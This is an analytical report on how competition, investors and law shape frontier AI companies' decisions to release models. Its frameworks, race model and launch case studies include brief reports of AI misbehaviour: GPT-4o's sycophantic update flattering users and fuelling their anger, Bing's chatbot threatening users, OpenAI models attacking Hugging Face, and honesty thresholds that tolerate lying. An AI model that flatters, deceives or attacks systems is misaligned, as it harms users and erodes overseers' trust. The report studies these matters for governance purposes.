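The Preparedness Framework also contains a marginal-risk clause, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

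Under these conditions, OpenAI cannot use the clause just because it expects a rival to launch soon, and it cannot use it in secret. But OpenAI's own staff judge the overall risk, and "more protective" is an easy standard to meet if the other developer has hardly any safeguards. The committee could still halt a release, because its power to do so doesn't depend on the framework.

### Anthropic's policy and who controls it

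Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally set a minimum safety standard. If a model became more capable than the company's safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training or delay deployment until the safeguards were adequate.

A footnote to version 2, from October 2024, made an exception even to this pause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this exception could apply on the basis of a forecast, before the competitor's model existed.

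Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, made competition part of the main rule. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Instead, Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of its planned safety work and regular reports on its models' risks. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

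The new version is more candid about what a company under competitive pressure would probably do, and a promise that Anthropic expected to break would not have protected anyone. But the new version also makes a rival's progress relevant to whether Anthropic delays a dangerous model. Someone has to judge how large the lead is, and the company's executives are likely to know its position best and to have the most to gain from a launch.

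Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors may balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. They have no equivalent of OpenAI's mission-only duty. Anthropic's main structural check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members neither work for the company nor invest in it. The Trust can elect a majority of the seven directors. Under version 2 of the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust, so the Trust could advise against a weaker rule but not veto it.

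*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's filing to list its shares, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special Class F share. Together with employees, they can overrule the Trust, which gains control only once enough founders have left. This may protect safety decisions from outside shareholders, who could otherwise vote for faster launches, but it protects the founders' decisions whether or not they favour safety. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

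### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Three other large developers also set floors, but each defines its floor differently. They revise these documents often, so the dates below matter.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a safety case before general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate. In the previous version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". This condition is looser than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause because it doesn't require Google DeepMind to confirm what a rival has done, tell the public or stay ahead of the rival's standard.

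The critical threshold in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with other available tools. A model is at the critical level, and Meta would stop developing it, if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned deployment. A model is at the high level if it gives significant help toward such a scenario without making it possible, and Meta would not release it until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. A model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe that other available tools already make possible, so Meta can reach a more lenient result without invoking or announcing an exception.

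xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, contains something the others mostly lack, a number. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in xAI's tests, which cover areas such as biological weapons. For honesty, it should lie in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark called MASK. An auditor could check both figures without knowing xAI's revenue or motives. They say little about the probability of real harm, however, and a floor that permits lying in almost half of the test cases is a low one.

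### What the law requires of the decision

European law comes closest to regulating the choice to launch. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits signatories to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. These are risks that could affect public health, safety or society on a large scale. Signatories must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and allow a safety margin. If a model fails the criteria, they must withhold, restrict or withdraw it, or add safeguards and assess it again.

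A signatory must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report that justifies going ahead with the model and explains how the company made the decision. The regulator can then examine the decision as well as the test results. It could ask why the company rejected a recommendation to wait, or whether a criterion became easier to meet shortly before the launch. The Code does not set a common limit on risk, so revenue can still influence the criteria each company writes for itself.

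Signing the Code is voluntary. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The EU's AI Act is binding, however, so a company that doesn't sign must still show that it assesses and reduces systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

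California's SB 53 concentrates on disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons.

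SB 53 does not set a maximum risk or prohibit a company from considering profit. A developer that published a weak framework and followed it would comply. In practice, the law holds companies to what they wrote. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and small compared with the revenue from a successful frontier model.

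SB 53 is also stricter than Meta about comparisons with other sources of danger. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore leave out instructions that are in a textbook, but not instructions that are available only from a rival's chatbot.

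New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows the Californian law. It too requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with higher penalties for repeated violations.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Effect on a release decision | Who can enforce it from outside | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-only duty | OpenAI's company directors | Excludes shareholders' gains on safety issues | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | OpenAI, though it cannot end the California agreement alone |
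| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Sets a floor, which a rival's conduct can lower | Nobody directly | OpenAI |
| Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | Sets a floor, mostly for public releases | California, under SB 53 | OpenAI, with published reasons |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic | Makes delay depend partly on Anthropic's lead | Nobody directly | Anthropic |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Permits a launch only if the company finds the risk acceptable | European Commission, through the AI Act | EU bodies, though companies set their own risk criteria |
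| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Requires a published framework and compliance with it | California's attorney general | California's legislature |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Requires a published framework and compliance with it | New York's attorney general | New York's legislature |

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version that would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amendments removed that prohibition, which would have given the state grounds to challenge a launch even if the developer had followed its own framework. But courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it, so a developer could have argued that the burden of delaying the launch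 was too great.

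## How rivals, investors and reputation press on the decision

How much a delay hurts a developer depends largely on what its rivals do in the meantime. A mathematical paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute explains how this dependence can lead every competitor to take more risk than any of them wants, even if a disaster would ruin them all.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

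Two numbers determine how fierce the race is. The first, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide for a team to close by dropping precautions. The second, enmity (e), measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins when e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

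Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains the team εse/µ. But the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of races that the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and no team can then do better by changing only its own safety. If µ/(en) is above 1, every team chooses total safety.

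With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, this gives s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. If both teams start at total safety, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one team drops to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and expects 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team then has a reason to cut its own safety, and the cuts continue until both teams reach 0.5. Each then expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it expected at the start. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would expect only 0.24, so the cutting stops.

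Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, x, a weak team knows it needs to take risks to win. With the same two teams, each chooses a safety level of s = x/2, and the probability of disaster rises to two thirds.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. To catch a leader with safety s, the second team would have to drop to s − Δ. It gains nothing from this if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), its expected payoff if the leader wins. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without being caught. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, it takes only a fifth of the possible precautions, and the probability of disaster is 80%.

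The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for four races:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity and a larger role for skill both reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless one will win. AI developers are probably closest to the case where teams know each other's capabilities, because they publish benchmark scores and can test each other's products. Keeping capabilities secret might make the race less dangerous, but it would also make it harder for outsiders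 to judge whether a model is dangerous.

The percentages are only illustrations, since µ and e have no measured values. The model is too pessimistic in describing a single race with one prize, because real developers release a new AI system every few months and a company that loses one round can win the next. But it is too optimistic in assuming that every team would lose everything in a disaster, since a company whose AI system helps a criminal may lose very little.

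Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *ai arms race*, pointed out two more omissions. The model has no government regulator, and safety in it can only slow a team down. But a team may need some safety for its AI to be useful at all. Such precautions would raise a team's score, so no team would want to drop them.

### What six weeks cost

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single measure called the Capabilities Index. The top score rises by about 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points every six weeks. In early September 2026, the best models from the two leading developers were 2 points apart. If the leader's score had stayed the same for six weeks while its rival's rose at the usual rate, the leader would have lost nearly all of its lead.

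Leads are also short. The median time at the top of the index was about seven weeks, so a model that launches six weeks late could miss most of its time in first place. But a company that loses the lead can expect another chance soon. The calculation also assumes all progress stops, whereas a company that holds back a finished model for more testing can keep working on the next one.

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, its CEO, called such a delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

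Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost in dollars. According to Mowshowitz, the company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. Sales therefore depend heavily on new launches.

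Suppose all of the growth came from new models and a delay pushed it back by six weeks. At 45% a quarter, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks, so the delay would reduce revenue by about 16%. In a quarter with $16.8 billion in revenue, that is about $2.6 billion. The adjusted operating profit for the quarter was about $1.8 billion, so the delay would turn it into a loss unless costs fell too.

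The true cost could be lower, because some growth comes from customers using older models more, or higher, if customers switch to a rival and stay there. Anthropic could survive either, since Mowshowitz puts its cash on hand at $131 billion, but an executive who approves the delay would still have to explain a quarterly loss.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe this problem to investors when it decided to sell shares to the public. An American company that plans a stock listing files a prospectus called an S-1, which must set out the risks to its business. Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, with about 94 pages on risks.

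Anthropic warned in the filing that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without "similar constraints", Yeni Şafak reported. It also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Its directors' duty to consider the public benefit may conflict with financial performance and lower the value of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

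In the filing, Anthropic also acknowledged that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Yet Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors, and that the company will not slow down on its own. Investors could conclude that caution and speed both threaten their money, and that management considers moving too slowly the more immediate threat.

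Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure. It has booked computing power years in advance and must pay for much of it whether or not it has a new model to sell. Yeni Şafak puts the commitments made since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a total of up to $807 billion, including conditional agreements. But many customers can stop spending at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and the five largest provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

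Risk warnings are weak evidence of how a company will behave. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over one they left out. The S-1 shows that Anthropic considered the cost of delay important enough to disclose, but not that this cost has ever changed a launch date.

The Reuters report *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) comes closer to describing an actual decision. In September 2026, three unnamed sources said that Anthropic was considering launching a new model before its listing to counter OpenAI's momentum after the release of Astra. Some investors had begun to doubt Anthropic's lead among business customers. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses platform, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. One source said that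 Anthropic was also evaluating the next model's safety as part of the discussion. If these accounts are right, Anthropic considered its rival's launch and the safety evidence together, which a safety-only rule is meant to prevent. The report doesn't show which mattered more.

### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion and ended the day worth roughly $1.8 trillion, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

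The new shareholders cannot force a faster launch by voting. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, leaving at most 49.9% for ordinary shares, according to the Los Angeles Times. This arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three of the seven founders remain at the company. But public investors can still sell, and a falling share price affects everyone who owns the stock.

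The people who make release decisions at Anthropic also own shares in it. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. Staff owned shares before the listing, but they can now see within minutes how a delay affects the share price. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands could cloud safety decisions that might hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model.

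Investors had already reacted strongly to slower growth. CNA's *Anthropic's soaring sales, steep losses put AI frenzy to IPO test* (2026) reported that in October, some cut their estimate of Anthropic's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after seeing some of its financial details. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors would also discount the shares because the company's legal form requires it to balance their interests against the public's.

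Sharma (2026) asks in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* who can make an AI company miss its revenue target. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. If the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other AI systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report. This requirement is a real check on the reasoning about rivals that companies find easiest to abuse.

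Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce that check. To sue over the Trust's terms, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year beforehand and throughout the case. Hardly anyone could afford a holding that large in a company valued at $1.8 trillion. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor quoted in the NPR report, says the founders and employees could use their power to overrule the Trust in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months of extra tests. Those founders and employees also own shares that would lose value during the delay.

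Sharma recommends that, before approving a launch, a board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills, customer obligations and effect on staff pay. Without this estimate, the board may find out only in launch week that it cannot afford to use its own safeguards.

A company can avoid some of this pressure by staying private. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made the timing ill-advised, The Straits Times reported. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since it could first see how the market received Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak. OpenAI's private investors still have their own expectations about growth.

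### Reputation and politics

A company known for caution has more to lose from a reckless launch, because customers and recruits chose it partly for that caution. In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Amodei responded with his essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, according to WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Concern for reputation may have encouraged him to write it, but his stated reasons are that AI progress had accelerated since the summer and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face.

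A company can also lose its reputation by falling behind. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users disliking several of its models while Astra impressed them. Customers notice a weak or late model immediately, but may never learn of a danger that extra testing removed. Visible caution therefore improves a company's reputation more reliably than useful caution does. For example, a long safety report impresses people whether or not the company delayed anything because of it.

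Political pressure has recently favoured fewer restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow all lawful uses of it, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply chain risk. One court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but another upheld the designation in September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic sees a risk of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers may delay purchases.

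The dispute was about how the government could use Claude, not when to release it. But executives elsewhere could learn that safety restrictions hurt a company politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action."

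Other politicians are pushing the opposite way. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions in Washington, where the balance of power is about to shift. A company that wants to please whoever is in office may therefore rush a release one year and delay one the next, even if the evidence about its models hasn't changed.

### The race to the top

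Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but argues that it can also make companies safer. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company can show that a responsible practice is feasible and attract people who value it, which puts pressure on competitors to copy it. He distinguishes this from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

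Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Many recruits have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports a similar effect with customers and the media.

In terms of the race model, Amodei argues that some precautions raise a team's score by attracting talented staff and customers. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see. But he doesn't name the practices or count how often rivals adopted them, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that mattered little to them, which would lead other companies to overestimate its importance.

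Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators is a better test, because outsiders can follow what happened. Embedded evaluators are independent experts who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic made the promise in September 2026, and OpenAI soon copied it. Mowshowitz finds, however, that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

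Practices that put a company at a greater commercial disadvantage have spread less well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, citing less careful competitors. If the race to the top worked for pauses, those competitors should have felt pressure to match the promise. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. That would be evidence of the company's restraint, but not of its effect on other companies.

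Amodei also acknowledges that a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices. If those practices are inadequate, as he believes, the harm outweighs the benefit. WPXI reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago, largely with the help of AI.

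On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and will remain under human control. He gave no measure of confidence and named nobody outside the company who could enforce the promise.

### Limits on every developer at once

A limit that applied to every team could remove the reason to cut corners on safety. Suppose a law required both teams in the earlier example to keep their safety at 0.9. Both would want the law, since each would expect a payoff of 0.45 instead of 0.25. But each would also be tempted to break it, because a team that secretly dropped to 0.8 would win 59.5% of the time and expect a payoff of about 0.48.

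Amodei's September essay proposed three steps towards such limits: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies may not be able to take the second step by themselves. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law also generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

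In November he proposed five principles for legislation:

- Developers must assess the risks of their models.
- They must test the models and undergo audits.
- They must admit embedded evaluators.
- Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.
- The industry must pace the frontier, so that safety work has time to keep up with new capabilities.

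He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep developers liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they complied with that law. Anthropic is also trying a small limit on its own pace. Lotz reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models. By Epoch's measure, the frontier moves about 0.6 points in that time, so Anthropic can test the idea without falling far behind.

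Among OpenAI's leaders, Pachocki favours common limits for all developers, while Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, favour limits that evolve. A fixed limit is easier to check but could soon be out of date. An evolving limit needs someone to update it, and every developer planning a launch would have an interest in influencing that person.

Critics suspect the largest companies want rules that suit them. An audit that costs a few million dollars is trivial for Anthropic but might stop a small competitor, and a limit on the speed of progress could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei says people have already accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik has the opposite worry, that the regulation the big companies propose amounts to self-regulation.

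Applying the rules only to the largest developers, as California does, would protect small companies from most of the cost. Keeping newcomers out might even reduce the danger, since races with fewer teams are usually safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the surviving companies would have more power and more influence over the limits.

Verification may be the harder problem. Mowshowitz doubts that a law can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. Embedded evaluators could help, but only if they have the access the companies promised, because they can see how a company produced its report. A speed limit on self-improvement would depend on these evaluators even more than a limit on releases would, because outsiders can see when a company launches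 a model but not how it uses the model internally.

The usual objection to any limit that applies only in democracies is competition from China. Amodei cites it in his case against a complete pause, but he argues that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China by other means, such as restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does.

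One published estimate suggests there is less room to slow down. Epoch, as reported by Yeni Şafak, puts openly available models, including those of the Chinese company Moonshot, only about four months behind the best closed ones. A common limit that delayed American developers by six weeks would use up about a third of that lead, and a four-month delay would use up all of it, unless the companies behind them slowed down too. They might, to the extent that they progress by imitating the leaders. The United States would probably need China's agreement for a longer limit, and so far the two governments have announced further talks and a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

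## Launches that went ahead over objections or with shortened testing

Executives rarely write down that they launched early because a rival was about to launch. Outsiders have to reconstruct such decisions from court testimony, companies' accounts of their own mistakes and journalists' unnamed sources. They also hear mostly about cases in which someone leaked, sued or suffered harm, so nobody knows how often AI companies override objections. But a few cases are documented well enough to show how it happens.

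### Skipping the review

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such uses in advance but had not reviewed this one. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified about the incident in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

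Campbell objected to the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have a process that people reliably followed before its models became more powerful. She did not think this model posed a huge risk. Microsoft told The New York Times in 2024 that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4. It then admitted that small tests had included results from an early version, and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards. A sworn witness and Microsoft agree that the test came before the review, but neither has explained why Microsoft didn't wait. After Microsoft released Bing more widely in February 2023, the chatbot soon produced declarations of love for a reporter and threats against other users. It is not known whether a proper review in India would have caught this.

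The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023, is about whether Altman falsely claimed that the model didn't need a review. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that briefly fired him that month, said in a deposition that he had wrongly claimed the legal department had exempted it. Her statement comes from a news report reposted by SarkariForms. The report places the launch in India, so it may have confused the launch with the Bing test, but the journalist Keach Hagey had reported a similar story in 2025. In her account, Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the lawyers had exempted the model, and the company's top lawyer told Murati that he had given no such advice. Murati testified by video at the trial that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’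 OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. He was answering a hypothetical question, so his reply is not evidence that Altman did this. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company. The jury found for OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned a charity's mission to enrich themselves, so the verdict doesn't establish what Altman said about the model.

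Claiming that a model is exempt from review is an effective way to bypass a safety board, because its members cannot object to a model they never examine. Even a mistaken claim works until somebody checks it. In Hagey's account, Murati checked by asking the lawyer.

### Setting the date before the tests

Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, about ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opened it to some users in March. Shortly before the release, two of Google's reviewers recommended blocking it because they thought Bard could make inaccurate and dangerous statements. The New York Times reported in April that their manager, Jen Gennai, had removed the recommendation from their review document and played down the risks. Gennai answered that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. She also said the reviewers were not supposed to judge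 whether Bard should proceed, because it was an experiment.

The report relied partly on unnamed employees, but Gennai confirmed in her reply that she edited the document and disputed only what the edit meant. Her point about experiments matters more than the edit, because if a company can take away its reviewers' power to object by calling a public release an experiment, it can do the same with the next release.

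In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Unnamed people told The Washington Post that the safety team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the testing team said the tests were complete but squeezed, and did not want to repeat the experience. Unnamed sources are weaker evidence than sworn testimony, but both sides agree that the testers were under pressure. They disagree about whether the pressure affected the quality of the tests.

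Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned within days of the launch. He accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products" (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Leike was describing the company's general priorities, which he said he had disagreed with its leaders about for some time. Florida's attorney general has since alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI disregarded safety warnings when it launched ChatGPT (Faegre Drinker, 2026). This allegation is much weaker evidence than Leike's account of his own experience.

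Shortening tests makes it more likely that a product launches with a serious flaw undetected. Suppose testers take two weeks on average to find a particular flaw, and are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking. They have a 39% chance of finding it within one week and a 78% chance within three. A company that launches after one week will usually have missed the flaw, and can truthfully say that its tests found nothing.

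A fixed launch date also means that delaying a release takes stronger evidence. A worrying test result that would justify two more weeks of testing on an open schedule may not justify cancelling a public event two days away.

### Popular with users, worrying to testers

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Sycophancy is researchers' term for this tendency to please. A week later, OpenAI gave an unusually frank account of its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

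OpenAI checked such updates in four ways. It ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in sessions known as "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI recorded their ratings, version preferences and usage.

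Automated tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o update generally looked good, and users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had no test for it in the launch process. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

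The test results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It then used similar ratings to judge the result. A model trained partly to win approval is likely to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. The automated tests didn't measure sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were the only evidence of a problem that didn't depend on users' approval.

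By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem. OpenAI has not estimated how many of these users received harmful answers.

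OpenAI said in that statement, reproduced on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Aidan McLaughlin, one of its model designers, also blamed a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. These explanations cover why the model behaved badly, but launching it was a separate mistake, because testers had noticed something off before the release.

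This is a borderline case of overriding objections, since the testers voiced unease but didn't ask anyone to stop the launch. OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the decision-makers knew, because the company had little reason to invent a warning that it then ignored. It is weaker evidence of their motives, since no outsider has checked it. The account doesn't mention revenue or a rival, and OpenAI hadn't planned to announce the update, so no public event depended on the date. Waiting another week would probably have done the company little harm.

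A safety-only rule might not have prevented the launch. It would have stopped OpenAI from counting the update's popularity in its favour, but the testers' unease would have mattered only if the company regarded a model's personality as a safety issue, which it did not do until after the rollback. Before then, testers effectively had to show that an update was bad enough to outweigh its popularity. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality on the basis of impressions alone, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers.

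### Rereading a threshold

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, while the company was trying to regain its lead in AI coding. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, states that the model passed the preset scores on all three of the company's cyber evaluations. The model completed 80% of the scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for the previous Codex model.

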